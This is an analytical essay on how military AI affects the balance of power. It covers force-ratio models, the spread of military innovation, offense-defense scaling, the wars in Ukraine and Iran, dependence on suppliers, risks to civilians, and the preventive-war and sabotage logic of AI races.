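Lower costs strengthen the case for numbers. An autonomous fighter needs no ejection seat, life support or pilot training, and an air force can store it for years, much like a missile. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. With equal spending on each, the square law implies that a J-20 would have to be about 22 times as effective as a robotic fighter to make up for being outnumbered. For comparison, RAND cites the German Me 262 jet of 1945, which had roughly a nine-to-one advantage over the American P-51D. RAND suggests that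 this is probably about as large as such an advantage can get against a sophisticated enemy.

The law assumes that every unit can find and fire at any enemy unit, and switches to a new target as soon as it destroys one. It also assumes that effectiveness stays constant, and that nobody retreats, runs out of ammunition or receives reinforcements. Real battles break these assumptions in several ways:

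- **Narrow ground.** On a mountain road only the leading vehicles can fight, so extra numbers wait behind them. Strength is then closer to effectiveness × number, and doubling effectiveness lets 1,000 units match 2,000.
- **Hidden enemies.** Artillery that fires into a wood without seeing its targets hits fewer of them as their number falls. This also weakens the advantage of numbers.
- **Decoys.** If the enemy puts one convincing decoy beside each real vehicle, half the shots go to decoys, which cancels a doubling of effectiveness.
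- **Targets that cannot shoot back.** A bombed factory does not destroy aircraft, so the law explains little about most of the 13,000 strikes on Iran.

AI may also improve decoys. The RAND report describes "fog of war machines", programs that coordinate false targets, generate fake radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. The researchers argue that hiders have a lasting mathematical advantage because combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. But programs often find good enough answers to NP-hard problems, which weakens this argument. A more convincing argument is that no AI system, however intelligent, can analyse information its sensors never collected.

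### Money, habits and the speed of adoption

The country that invents a technology doesn't always gain the most from it. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives the example of the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918. The British had the world's best battleship fleet and at first saw carriers as a source of spotter planes for it. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields, which changed naval warfare.

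Horowitz's theory is that the speed at which a military innovation spreads, and who benefits, depend on how much money and organisational change it requires. The financial cost depends on the price of the equipment and on whether it comes from commercial technology. Organisational change is hardest when an innovation threatens a force's main task or the standing of its elite. For example, an air force led by fighter pilots may welcome AI that advises pilots but resist AI that replaces them.

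Michael Horowitz argues that if military AI stays close to civilian products, it will spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armed forces. If the most useful military AI comes from defence research, or needs more computing power than most states can afford, he expects the leaders to stay ahead for longer. In a separate essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he expects the advantage of moving first to be limited in most applications because AI is a general-purpose technology.

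Maven's use of Claude and then Grok fits the first future, because both are versions of commercial products. Mishra and colleagues point out that smaller states can license such models too, and cite an estimate that world military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023. Even the larger sum would not buy one modern American aircraft carrier, so for many states the main obstacle is likely to be acquiring the satellites, weapons and trained staff that the software works with.

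A new technology can also reduce the value of what leading states already own. CSET's *National Power After AI* gives the example of Blitzkrieg, in which Germany combined motor vehicles and radios in a new way. A state that has spent decades building a small fleet of expensive crewed aircraft has more to lose from cheap drones than one starting afresh.

### Electricity as a guide to AI

In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) use the adoption of electricity by armed forces to dispute the idea that a general-purpose technology evens out military power. Electricity changed war mainly through searchlights, gun controls, telephones and radio, rather than the death rays that writers imagined in the late nineteenth century. It also let factories mass-produce weapons. American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined.

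These benefits went to armed forces with a strong electrical industry behind them. Before 1914, Russia's military tried hard to keep up by training scientists, paying for research and subsidising domestic firms. Its electric mines were good enough for Japan to send a delegation to study them. But Russia relied on foreign suppliers for important components and had few skilled workers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans had access to detailed Russian communications and marching orders, and captured 100,000 men.

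Russia was also poorer than Britain, which could explain the gap without any special role for the electrical industry. Ding and Dafoe therefore compared the two countries' submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, so general poverty or backward commanders can't explain the whole gap. The comparison strengthens their argument, but they acknowledge the limits of a single case. Tannenberg was also a failure of Russian generalship.

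Difficulty recruiting skilled staff could hold back military AI, as it did the military use of electricity. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. Ding and Dafoe expect armed forces that can draw on many competent engineers to gain the most from AI, because a few star researchers cannot adapt general models to hundreds of military tasks.

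Ding makes a similar case about whole economies in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. In *How Diffusing New Technologies Defines Great Powers with Jeffrey Ding*, Erixon summarises the book's argument that spreading a technology across many sectors matters more than having it first. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding attributes Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution more to the gradual spread of machinery through its economy than to the famous cotton mills.

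Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI follows the timetable of electricity, its main military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. That looks too slow for some uses, because software can spread over computers and networks that armies already own. Maven reached 100,000 users nine years after the project began. But user numbers do not measure how far an army has changed the way it fights, and Stanley's admission that his department could not yet connect its supply data fits Ding and Dafoe's account of slow, uneven adoption.

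Horowitz could be right about particular kinds of fighting, where cheap drones and licensed models may narrow the gap. Ding and Dafoe could also be right that states with strong industries gain more across their whole armed forces. The electricity case does not show that the United States will stay ahead of China, because China's large AI industry and enormous factories put it in a much better position than Russia was in 1914.

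### Whether investment favours attack or defence

An advantage in attack is worth less if the same technology also makes defence easier. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of ground invasion and software flaws (*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, 2019), increased investment by both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

In their invasion model, an attacker can strike at any of ten points along a border, and the defender, who doesn't know where the attack will come, spreads its forces evenly. At most ten brigades can usefully fight at one point, and the attacker loses two brigades for each defending brigade it destroys. The table gives the results for two forces of equal size.

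| Brigades on each side | Defending brigades at each point | Attacking brigades that break through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8 |
| 20 | 2 | 12 |
| 40 | 4 | 8 |
| 50 | 5 | 0 |

If each side has 20 brigades on a border, the attacker can overwhelm thinly held points, but if each has 50, the defender has no weak points left. This matters for AI because robots could let both sides put many more units on the same border.

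The same pattern appears when an attacker and a defender both search the defender's software for flaws. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds ten at random, about nine of the attacker's ten are unknown to the defender. If each finds 50, the attacker has about 25 that the defender has missed. If each finds 90, the number falls back to about nine, and it reaches zero when the defender finds them all.

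The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both used similar AI tools and found the same flaws, the defender would benefit sooner. Finding a flaw is easier than repairing it on every computer, which helps the attacker. According to ScienceBlog, RAND's researchers think defenders have a better chance if AI writes safer software in the first place, but they warn that an enemy who takes over an AI security program could gain access to the whole network.

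In missile defence, more missiles get through as an attack grows, even if the defender adds interceptors at the same rate. If a defender fires two interceptors at each missile and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, 4 per cent of the missiles get through. That is four missiles out of 100, or 40 out of 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to stop every missile, partly because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Defensive drones may do better because they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn.

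These models show that more investment does not always favour the attacker, because beyond some point further growth favours the defence. They can't establish whether today's armed forces have passed that point, and they mostly compare sides that invest equally. A state with far more drones or better software than its enemy may still have an advantage in attack beyond that point.

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, doubts that new technology revolutionises war as often as its advocates expect. In his book *Military Power* (2004), he argued that modern weapons are most destructive against exposed troops. Armies that disperse, use cover and coordinate their infantry, tanks and artillery can survive much of that firepower. By this argument, the advantage from AI targeting depends heavily on the enemy's skill. Biddle's theory mainly concerns ground combat, though, and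 fixed targets such as oil refineries cannot use these defences.

### The test in Ukraine and Iran

The liberation of Kherson in November 2022 is the best example from the war in Ukraine of AI-supported strikes contributing to a political gain. Ukraine's software helped it locate Russian positions, and long-range strikes on bridges made it hard for Russia to supply its troops west of the Dnipro river. Russia withdrew, and Ukraine recovered a regional capital. But Ukraine also relied on Western rockets, ground troops to press the attack and the wide river behind the Russian troops, so it is hard to say how much of the success came from the software.

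Ukraine still had such software in the summer of 2023, when its offensive in the south failed to break through Russian minefields and trenches. Russia had prepared its defences in depth, and both sides adapted with drones and jamming. At the end of 2025 Russia still held about a fifth of the country. Ukraine might have lost more territory without AI, but better targeting had not enabled it to recover all its territory, as its government sought to do.

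Iran is a clearer test of superiority in strikes, because the United States could attack far more targets than Iran could. Yet in December, months after the 13,000 strikes, Iran could still threaten the region's oil terminals, and Trump was weighing another round of bombing. Whatever Iran had lost or conceded by then, Washington and Jerusalem did not consider the outcome settled.

The campaign may have achieved narrower military aims, such as destroying missile sites or delaying weapons production, and Washington could count those results within hours. But bombing could make Iran's leaders accept Washington's terms only if they preferred those terms to more bombing, which depended on what they feared, what Washington offered and whether they believed the offer.

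Both wars show that an army can gain a real advantage in finding and hitting targets without gaining an equally large advantage in achieving its war aims. They don't show how AI would affect a war between two states that both have a lot of it, because Ukraine received much of its intelligence and software from abroad, and Iran had no publicly known targeting system that was comparable.

### How far behind the leaders are their rivals?

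Rivals are probably months rather than years behind the leading American models. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged by an average of about three months. The two estimates used different comparisons, and neither covers models released later in 2026.

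The time an army takes to adopt a model can matter more than the time a company takes to build it. If China obtained a model seven months after the United States, but its armed forces needed 12 months to test and install it while American forces needed 24, China would have it in service after 19 months, five months before the United States. Disputes with suppliers, such as the one between the US government and Anthropic, can also use up a lead.

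The lag in specialised military systems could be longer. General tests measure skills such as mathematics and programming, not how well a model recognises a camouflaged launcher in a radar image. Learning to do that requires images and combat records that a rival cannot download, which supports Goldman and Grossman's emphasis on data. But a lead built on such data may not carry over to another war. Maven's early software did worse outside the deserts shown in most of its training images, and a war around Taiwan would take place largely at sea.

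A seven-month lead is worth more in a short war than in a long one. The campaign against Iran lasted 38 days, less than a fifth of that lead, so a rival seven months behind at the start would have stayed behind throughout. In a war that lasts years, as in Ukraine, the follower can match the model the leader started with long before the fighting ends. The leader will have newer models by then, but it can't count on keeping its original advantage.

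Open-weight models also have the advantage that no supplier can switch them off, which may not be true of a better commercial model. A state still needs enough chips and electricity to run them for thousands of users. For routine work such as translating messages or sorting reports, a model a few months behind the best may be good enough. The lag is more serious in cyber operations, where the first side to find a flaw can use it before the other side repairs it.

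### Could very advanced AI be decisive?

Some analysts expect artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, to end this pattern of rivals catching up. Jim Mitre of RAND, who testified to the US Senate about the technology, asks in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) what a government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million of the best programmers on demand. One danger he names is a "splendid first cyber strike", which would exploit so many weaknesses at once that the attacker would gain a decisive advantage. He presents this as a possibility and does not estimate its likelihood.

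In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state with sole control of AI far beyond human ability could dominate all others. They expect rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain that control before it succeeds, which would make the advantage hard to obtain even if it is possible. At the time, Wang led Scale AI, which has an interest in persuading governments that AI is central to their security.

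In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal ties the size of AI's effect to the unresolved question of whether models will keep improving predictably as developers add data and computing power. Many leaders of AI companies think they will. If those leaders are right, Segal writes, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years and transform geopolitics. If progress slows, familiar limits such as industry and military organisation will matter more.

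Production is one limit even for a superintelligent adviser, because somebody has to build the weapons it designs. If a state's drone output doubles every six months, a seven-month lead gives it a little over twice its rival's output, which is a large advantage but does not guarantee victory. If AI lets factories double their output every month, the same lead gives it 128 times as much. The case for a decisive advantage therefore depends partly on how fast AI can expand mines, factories and power supplies, and nobody has shown that it could double them every month.

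Geography and countermeasures also limit the advantage. An army invading Taiwan would still have to cross the Taiwan Strait, and submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks most signals. A cyber attack might shut down a country's air defences for two days, but the attacker would need aircraft and troops ready to act in that time. Defenders can keep isolated networks, spare equipment and manual controls. These protections are reasons to doubt a quick and complete victory, but they do not rule one out, because very advanced AI could weaken each of them.

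The belief that AI gives a decisive military advantage could be dangerous even if it is false. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn of an all-out race between states that expect the first to develop artificial general intelligence to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the AI industry more resilient, so that a state can withstand an attack and has less reason to fear falling briefly behind.

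## What can states without advanced military AI do?

States without advanced military AI can buy it, adapt a free model, make an enemy's software less useful, or threaten to retaliate by other means. The best choice depends on what a state lacks. Models are the easiest to get, because anyone can download one that is only months behind the best. Data and computing power are harder to acquire. Garcia, in *AI in military decision-making*, expects the gap between North and South to widen because most developing countries lack the resources to compete. Ukraine and several European states have advanced tools but depend on foreign companies to keep them working.

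Much of the evidence on weaker states is about remotely piloted drones. Like AI targeting, drones let a state find and strike targets cheaply, but we can learn little from them about how leaders would use an AI system's advice.

### Buying or adapting the technology

Buying from a leading state is quick but can be expensive. In February 2024 the United States approved the sale of 31 armed MQ-9B drones to India for about $3.99 billion, or almost $130 million each. ISSI, a research institute in Islamabad, describes India's drone purchases as a threat to Pakistan, which is developing its own drones in response (ISSI, 2024).

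Many poorer states buy cheaper drones. African governments have signed at least 15 agreements a year since 2020 to acquire military drones, according to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa’s Armed Conflicts* (2025). Their reasons include low prices, better surveillance and the ability to attack an exposed enemy at little risk to themselves.

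Adapting an open model costs even less. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at military institutes, had turned a version of Meta's Llama into a military intelligence tool by training it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had little power to enforce the ban once people had downloaded the model. A smaller state could copy the method if it had suitable records and enough chips. The published work did not show that the tool had helped in a real operation.

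### Hiding, deceiving and attacking data

A weaker state can also make its forces harder to find. By early April 2026 Iran was moving missile launchers into bunkers and caves and setting out many decoys, according to Ynet. US officials did not know how many of the launchers they had destroyed were real. In mid-March Israeli officials had estimated that about two-thirds of Iran's launchers were gone, but *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that a week of intensive bombing had barely changed the total.

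After five weeks of US-led strikes on more than 11,000 targets, Iran still had a substantial part of its missile force, according to US intelligence assessments described in i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*. But hiding launchers limits their use, because a launcher in a cave must come out to fire, and crews who spend time moving and concealing it launch fewer missiles.

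Deception can work in attack too. In its war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan converted old crop-dusting planes into drones and flew them as bait. When Armenian crews switched on their air defences, Azerbaijan located and destroyed the systems. *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) reports that Azerbaijan's Turkish-made drones destroyed $1 billion worth of Armenian equipment. The bait was cheap, but it would have achieved little without the armed drones.

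Attacking an opponent's data is harder for a weak state because it requires access. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2009 that militants in Iraq had intercepted live video from American drones using software that cost about $26. They could do this because the United States had not encrypted the video, a weakness that engineers could fix. Corrupting a target database would be more damaging but would require deeper access.

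Cyber attacks can also spread to civilian systems. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its attack on the Viasat satellite network cut off remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines.

### Threatening retaliation

Iran has also tried to deter attacks by making other countries suffer the consequences. Its strikes on Gulf states hit industrial sites in Qatar and Oman, countries that Middle East Forum's *The Biggest Intelligence Failure of the Iran War* describes as sympathetic to Tehran. Abdollahi later applied the same kind of pressure by threatening the region's oil terminals. This gave Washington a reason to hesitate, but it risked turning neighbours into enemies and endangered many people who had no say in the war.

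Nuclear weapons are the strongest deterrent available to a weaker state. North Korea tested its first in 2006, and by the end of 2017 the UN Security Council had banned most of its usual exports, including coal, textiles and seafood. Trying to build them can also provoke an attack, as when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Even a completed arsenal does not deter every strike. India bombed targets in Pakistan in May 2025, although Pakistan has had nuclear weapons for decades.

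### What a supplier can see, change or switch off

A state that buys military software may have to trust the supplier with its secrets. In December 2024 the Swiss army concluded that the US government and its intelligence agencies might gain access to sensitive data held in Palantir's software, and that no technical measure could prevent a leak. A netzpolitik.org article, translated by fackel in *Swiss Gov't Rejects Palantir, Citing 'Devastating Risks'*, reported this conclusion. The army's conclusion concerned a product for tracking equipment, not Maven, and described a risk rather than a known leak.

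Suppliers can also change a service during a war. Ukraine steers many of its drones through Starshield, the military version of Starlink satellite internet, which SpaceX provides under US government contracts. Starshield provides communications rather than AI, but a drone that loses its link may be useless however good its software is. On the night of 13 October 2026, Starshield began to cut connections to anything moving faster than about 100 miles an hour (161 km/h). The limit ended on 24 October but was back by 12 November. By late November it applied only over Russian-occupied territory, according to Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, which cites two unnamed military sources.

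The limit matters most for drones that attack supply lines well behind the front. TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026) reports that these drones normally fly at about twice the permitted speed. Under the limit, a 100-kilometre flight takes about 37 minutes instead of 19. If half the drones survived the faster flight and the danger per minute stayed the same, only a quarter would survive the slower one, so Ukraine would have to launch twice as many for each hit. Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a Wall Street Journal report, quotes a pilot who says his unit now needs "more work for the same result".

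The limit also affected civilians. President Volodymyr Zelensky said on 12 November that interceptors had been too slow to stop some Russian attacks and that this was helping Russia to kill more Ukrainians (statement reproduced in Digi24's *Starlink se confruntă din nou cu restricții în Ucraina*, 2026). Nobody has published a count of deaths caused by the limit.

Ukraine does not know whom to persuade about restrictions on Starshield. Musk has said that the US military and ultimately the president decide on them, while Hegseth has suggested that SpaceX could impose them under its terms of service, according to Outlook India's *Starshield Row Returns*. SpaceX denies having changed anything, but the Wall Street Journal reports that Musk ordered the October limit.

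A supplier's power to disconnect users can also help a client. In February 2026 Ukraine's government began having unregistered Starlink terminals cut off, and Russian troops complained of mass outages along the front. Origo's *Mindkét oldalon leállt a Starlink a fronton* (2026) reports that some Ukrainian soldiers lost service too. Services can also fail by accident. Mediafax's *Pana de rețea globală a Starlink a afectat comunicațiile militare ucrainene* reports that a software fault took Starlink down along the whole front for more than two hours in July 2025.

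Palantir says NATO's version of Maven has no "kill switch". Even if so, a client could struggle without the company's updates and engineers. Palantir's staff may spend months inside an organisation adapting the platform, and a researcher quoted in infoLibre's *Europa busca reducir su dependencia de Palantir* says no two clients use the same version. Each adaptation makes the software more useful but also harder to replace. Even the United States can lose a supplier, as its dispute with Anthropic showed.

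### How governments have responded

European governments are trying to reduce their dependence on Palantir while continuing to use its software. NATO bought Palantir's Maven system in spring 2025, only six months after defining what it needed, according to Adevărul's *Europa, în genunchi în fața gigantului Palantir*. In June 2026 the alliance declared the system ready for routine use. Britain has signed a three-year defence contract with Palantir worth £240 million, according to Investor.bg's *Защо Европа се дистанцира от Palantir?*.

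Others are looking elsewhere. The Singapore broadcaster CNA carried a Reuters survey of their plans in November 2026, CNA's *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*:

| Country | Plan | Reported timetable or limit |
|---|---|---|
| France | A national platform, Arcadia, with several suppliers | Ready for use in the field by mid-2027 |
| Germany | A shortlist that leaves out Palantir | About 80% of what the army needs within a year |
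| Netherlands | A European alternative to its present Palantir software | Within two years |

The German estimate comes from one unnamed person, who accepted that the alternatives would not match Palantir. Spain's government has gone further and told partly state-owned companies to exclude Palantir from future tenders, according to ERR's *Euroopa otsib viise Palantiri-sõltuvusest vabanemiseks*.

Switching software companies solves only part of the problem. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on innovation, told Politico that Europeans often confuse reliance on a single supplier, reliance on foreign infrastructure and control over data. A French program that runs on American cloud servers would solve the problem of relying on a single supplier but not that of relying on foreign infrastructure. Europe also doesn't make the chips it needs.

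Gulf governments have mainly tried to secure computing power. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a very large AI data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In November the US government allowed the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips. The computers will be in the Gulf, but further purchases depend on American export licences.

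South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to build its own general-purpose AI models, and India is paying domestic companies to do the same. Both programmes are largely civilian, and neither is evidence that an army can now manage without foreign targeting software.

### How asymmetry endangers civilians

When a weaker force moves into towns, both correct and mistaken strikes become more dangerous to civilians. Suppose an attacker's software finds every missile launcher but also mistakes one lorry in 100 for a launcher. In a desert with ten launchers and 100 lorries, it marks ten launchers and one lorry. In a city with ten launchers and 5,000 lorries, it marks the launchers and 50 lorries, so five out of six of its marks are wrong even though its error rate is the same.

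The law of war requires defenders, as far as feasible, to keep military targets away from densely populated areas. If they don't, the attacker must still count nearby civilians when judging proportionality. Defenders can sometimes hide weapons without endangering civilians, for example by putting a launcher in a remote cave, but small armed groups often have nowhere like that to hide.

*Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) explains that militants live among civilians because they would lose an open battle, and that they can gain support when their opponent kills civilians. In Vietnam, for example, the government lost control in areas that the United States had bombed heavily. A stronger army therefore has a military as well as a legal reason to avoid killing civilians, but a group that benefits from civilian deaths has less reason to move away from civilians.

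### Does low risk make leaders readier to use force?

Walsh and Schulzke explain the main argument through bargaining. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 points to each, the stronger has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 20 points by fighting. The stronger state expects to gain 40 points from war, so it will accept any settlement that gives it more. The weaker state expects to gain 20, so it would concede up to 80. If drones reduce the stronger state's losses from fighting to 5 points, it will insist on at least 55. The range of possible settlements shrinks from 40 points to 25, and war becomes more attractive to the stronger state.

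Peace is still possible in this example, but on worse terms for the weaker state. In Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that armed drones let states make cheap, credible threats against opponents that lack them. A state with drones might then get its way without firing.

American practice fits part of the argument. Unmanned air strikes rose from about 50 under President George W. Bush to more than 500 under Barack Obama, according to *How Will Trump Wage War?* in Political Violence at a Glance. *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2017) uses the two presidents' language to measure their attitudes to risk, and links Obama's reliance on drones to his greater caution. But drones also became better and more plentiful during those years, and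 some of the strikes may have replaced attacks by crewed aircraft.

Chavez and Gannon (2023) studied US military operations from 1989 to 2021 and found that presidents with higher disapproval ratings tended to use more advanced technology. This suggests that leaders choose such technology partly to limit political risk, but it does not establish that they would have stayed out of those conflicts without it.

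The evidence on whether autonomous weapons make states more likely to start wars is weaker. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation published by RAND, modelled a confrontation between major powers over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost or increasing the political benefits, though none of these effects was certain. The dissertation also found that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russian public support for a proposed intervention.

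Drones may also keep a clash from growing. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. To test this difference, Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, gave seven teams with military experience the same fictional crisis, in which an enemy missile destroyed a US reconnaissance aircraft. None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three teams that lost a crewed plane and its crew of four did.

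If aircraft type made no difference and three teams were going to choose strikes anyway, a split this clean would occur by chance one time in 35. Still, seven games are very few, and the players knew that nobody would die. The result also concerns the response to losing a drone, not to people being killed by one.

This research gives good reason to expect leaders to choose low-risk weapons more often, but only limited evidence that these weapons lead them to start more wars. AI advice alone does not reduce the risk to soldiers, so the argument applies mainly when a state combines that advice with drones or long-range missiles.

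### Does cheap software help the weaker side most?

Some people argue that AI will help weaker states most, because software costs little to copy. Drones have already spread far beyond rich states. Schwartz and colleagues report that 91 non-state groups launched drone attacks in 2023, up from six in 2018, while the number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40. In Myanmar, one rebel engineer built drones in a cave with a 3D printer, parts from commercial Chinese drones and advice from online chat rooms.

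The same access can help groups that attack civilians. Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict* describes how drones carrying explosives killed more than 89 soldiers and civilians at a military graduation ceremony in Homs, Syria, in October 2023.

Ukraine is the strongest example of a weaker state using cheap technology well. Drones caused 70 per cent of battlefield casualties there in 2024, according to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, and have helped Ukraine hold off a much larger army. Mint reports that Ukraine's longer-range drones played a major part in limiting Russia to tiny territorial gains in 2026.

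Governments can copy the technology too. Schwartz and colleagues argue that cheap drones made Ethiopia's government less willing to negotiate and may have added thousands of civilian casualties. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the M23 rebels relied partly on Rwandan drone strikes to capture the cities of Goma and Bukavu. Better AI does not necessarily change a weaker side's strategy. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) concludes that AI almost certainly improved Iran's cyber operations, propaganda and targeting, but that Iran still relied on the same indirect methods.

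These cases suggest that cheap technology is more likely to help a weaker side avoid defeat than to help it win. Defenders can use drones to spot an advance and attack exposed troops, which makes it hard for either side to take territory. A long stalemate may preserve a weaker state's independence, but its civilians have to live through a longer war.

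## Does an AI advantage make war or nuclear use more likely?

An AI advantage can make war more likely if a state expects a rival's lead to grow so large, so quickly, that fighting now looks better than bargaining later. It can make nuclear use more likely if a state fears that AI will expose its nuclear weapons or mislead its warning systems. Secure nuclear forces reduce both dangers, because they make war ruinous even for the side that is ahead. Two leading AI powers have never fought a war, so the evidence comes from bargaining theory, expert assessments, war games and survey experiments.

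### Why a declining state might attack

The theory of preventive war starts from the fact that war destroys lives and property, so two states could both do better by agreeing in advance on roughly the division that a war would produce. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon argued that one reason they sometimes fail to do so is that no higher authority can hold a state to its promises. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that this problem can lead to war when a large, rapid shift in the balance of power is coming.

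In a simple example, two states dispute a prize worth 100, and a war over it would cost each of them 10. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning today, so fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to either side. One of them expects its rival's chance to rise to 80 per cent. War will then be worth 80 − 10 = 70 to the rival, which will refuse any deal that gives it less. The declining state can therefore expect at most 30 from a later deal, so it does better to fight now, which is worth 40.

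The rising state would also prefer to avoid this war. It could promise to take only 55 later and leave 45 for the declining state, which would be better for both than fighting now. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both sides know that this promise can't be relied on once the rising state is dominant.

The example assumes that the rival cannot pay enough today to make up the difference of 10. That is realistic if the prize yields its value slowly. If the prize is an oil field that earns 5 a year for 20 years, even all of the first year's revenue would not close the gap. A slower shift in power would leave time for more payments.

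A smaller shift need not lead to war, as the table shows.

| Rival's later chance of winning | What war will be worth to the rival | Best later deal for the declining state | Is fighting now, worth 40, better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 50 | No |
| 70% | 60 | 40 | Equal |
| 80% | 70 | 30 | Yes |

Fighting becomes the better choice when the shift is worth more than what the two sides would together lose by fighting, which is 20 in this example. Peace saves them that 20, but if the shift is larger, the rising state cannot offer the other state enough to keep the peace.

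Powell applies the same reasoning to surprise attacks. If whichever side strikes first wins 65 per cent of the time, each expects 65 − 10 = 55 from attacking, and no division of 100 can give both 55. A state that waits gives its opponent the chance to strike first. Both could still gain from a promise not to strike, but neither can trust the other to keep it.

He also describes how war could start without a shift in power. Deterring a rival year after year is expensive, and a state may decide that one war to remove the threat would cost less. An AI race that required ever more chips, power stations and drones could tempt a state into such a war even if neither side pulled ahead.

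### Why AI makes the estimates unreliable

AI could produce the large, fast shift that the theory requires, but a better model does not by itself raise a state's chance of victory from 50 to 80 per cent. Rivals' models probably trail the leading ones by months, and armed forces take time to adopt new models. But leaders base their decisions on what they expect, and they may expect far more than AI delivers.

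Progress in AI is harder to observe than progress in older weapons. Analysts can count aircraft and see data centres in satellite images, but the images don't show how well the software inside works. Companies exaggerate their progress to attract investors, and defence ministries may do the same to frighten opponents or obtain money. A government may also hide a real success so that nobody copies or sabotages it.

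In the bargaining example, a modest error is enough to cause a war. Suppose the declining state thinks its rival's chance of winning will rise to either 60 or 80 per cent. If it considers both equally likely, waiting is worth 40 on average, the same as fighting. If a boastful announcement leads it to raise the probability of the larger rise from 50 to 60 per cent, waiting is worth only 38. It then attacks, although the true rise may have been the smaller one, which would not have given it a reason to attack.

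In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly to stop weapons programmes that, as inspectors later established, no longer existed. Inspectors knew what a chemical weapons plant looked like, but they would find it harder to tell whether a computer cluster was training a military planning system or a medical chatbot.

A rising state could try to calm its rival by limiting its own future power. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, notes that states often do this by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. A government could likewise cap the size of its data centres and admit inspectors. But it would also lose civilian benefits, since hospitals and factories use the same technology. The rival might also suspect that the AI work had moved elsewhere.

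### Sabotage as an alternative to war

A state that fears a rival's AI could damage the rival's AI project instead of starting a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for sole dominance in AI. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that restrains nuclear powers. A government that expects sabotage has little reason to make such a bid.

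A rival's sabotage could escalate from secretly corrupting a model during training to open cyber attacks and, as a last resort, bombing data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to keep the standoff stable by making clear which actions would bring which response. They also favour inspections, and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

In the bargaining example, sabotage is attractive because it could prevent the shift in power for much less than the 10 that war costs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cases where states used sabotage against nuclear programmes: Allied operations against Nazi Germany, US and Israeli cyber attacks on Iran, and US cyber operations against North Korea. The results have been mixed. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and Israel and the United States still bombed Iran's nuclear sites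 in 2025, despite the earlier attacks on its equipment.

Sabotage deters only if each side can see what the other is doing and disrupt it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the proposal to deter by sabotage understates how hard reliable observation is. A government could miss a breakthrough and act too late, or misread an ordinary project and attack for no reason. If a programming error makes a training run fail, its owners may also mistake the failure for an attack.

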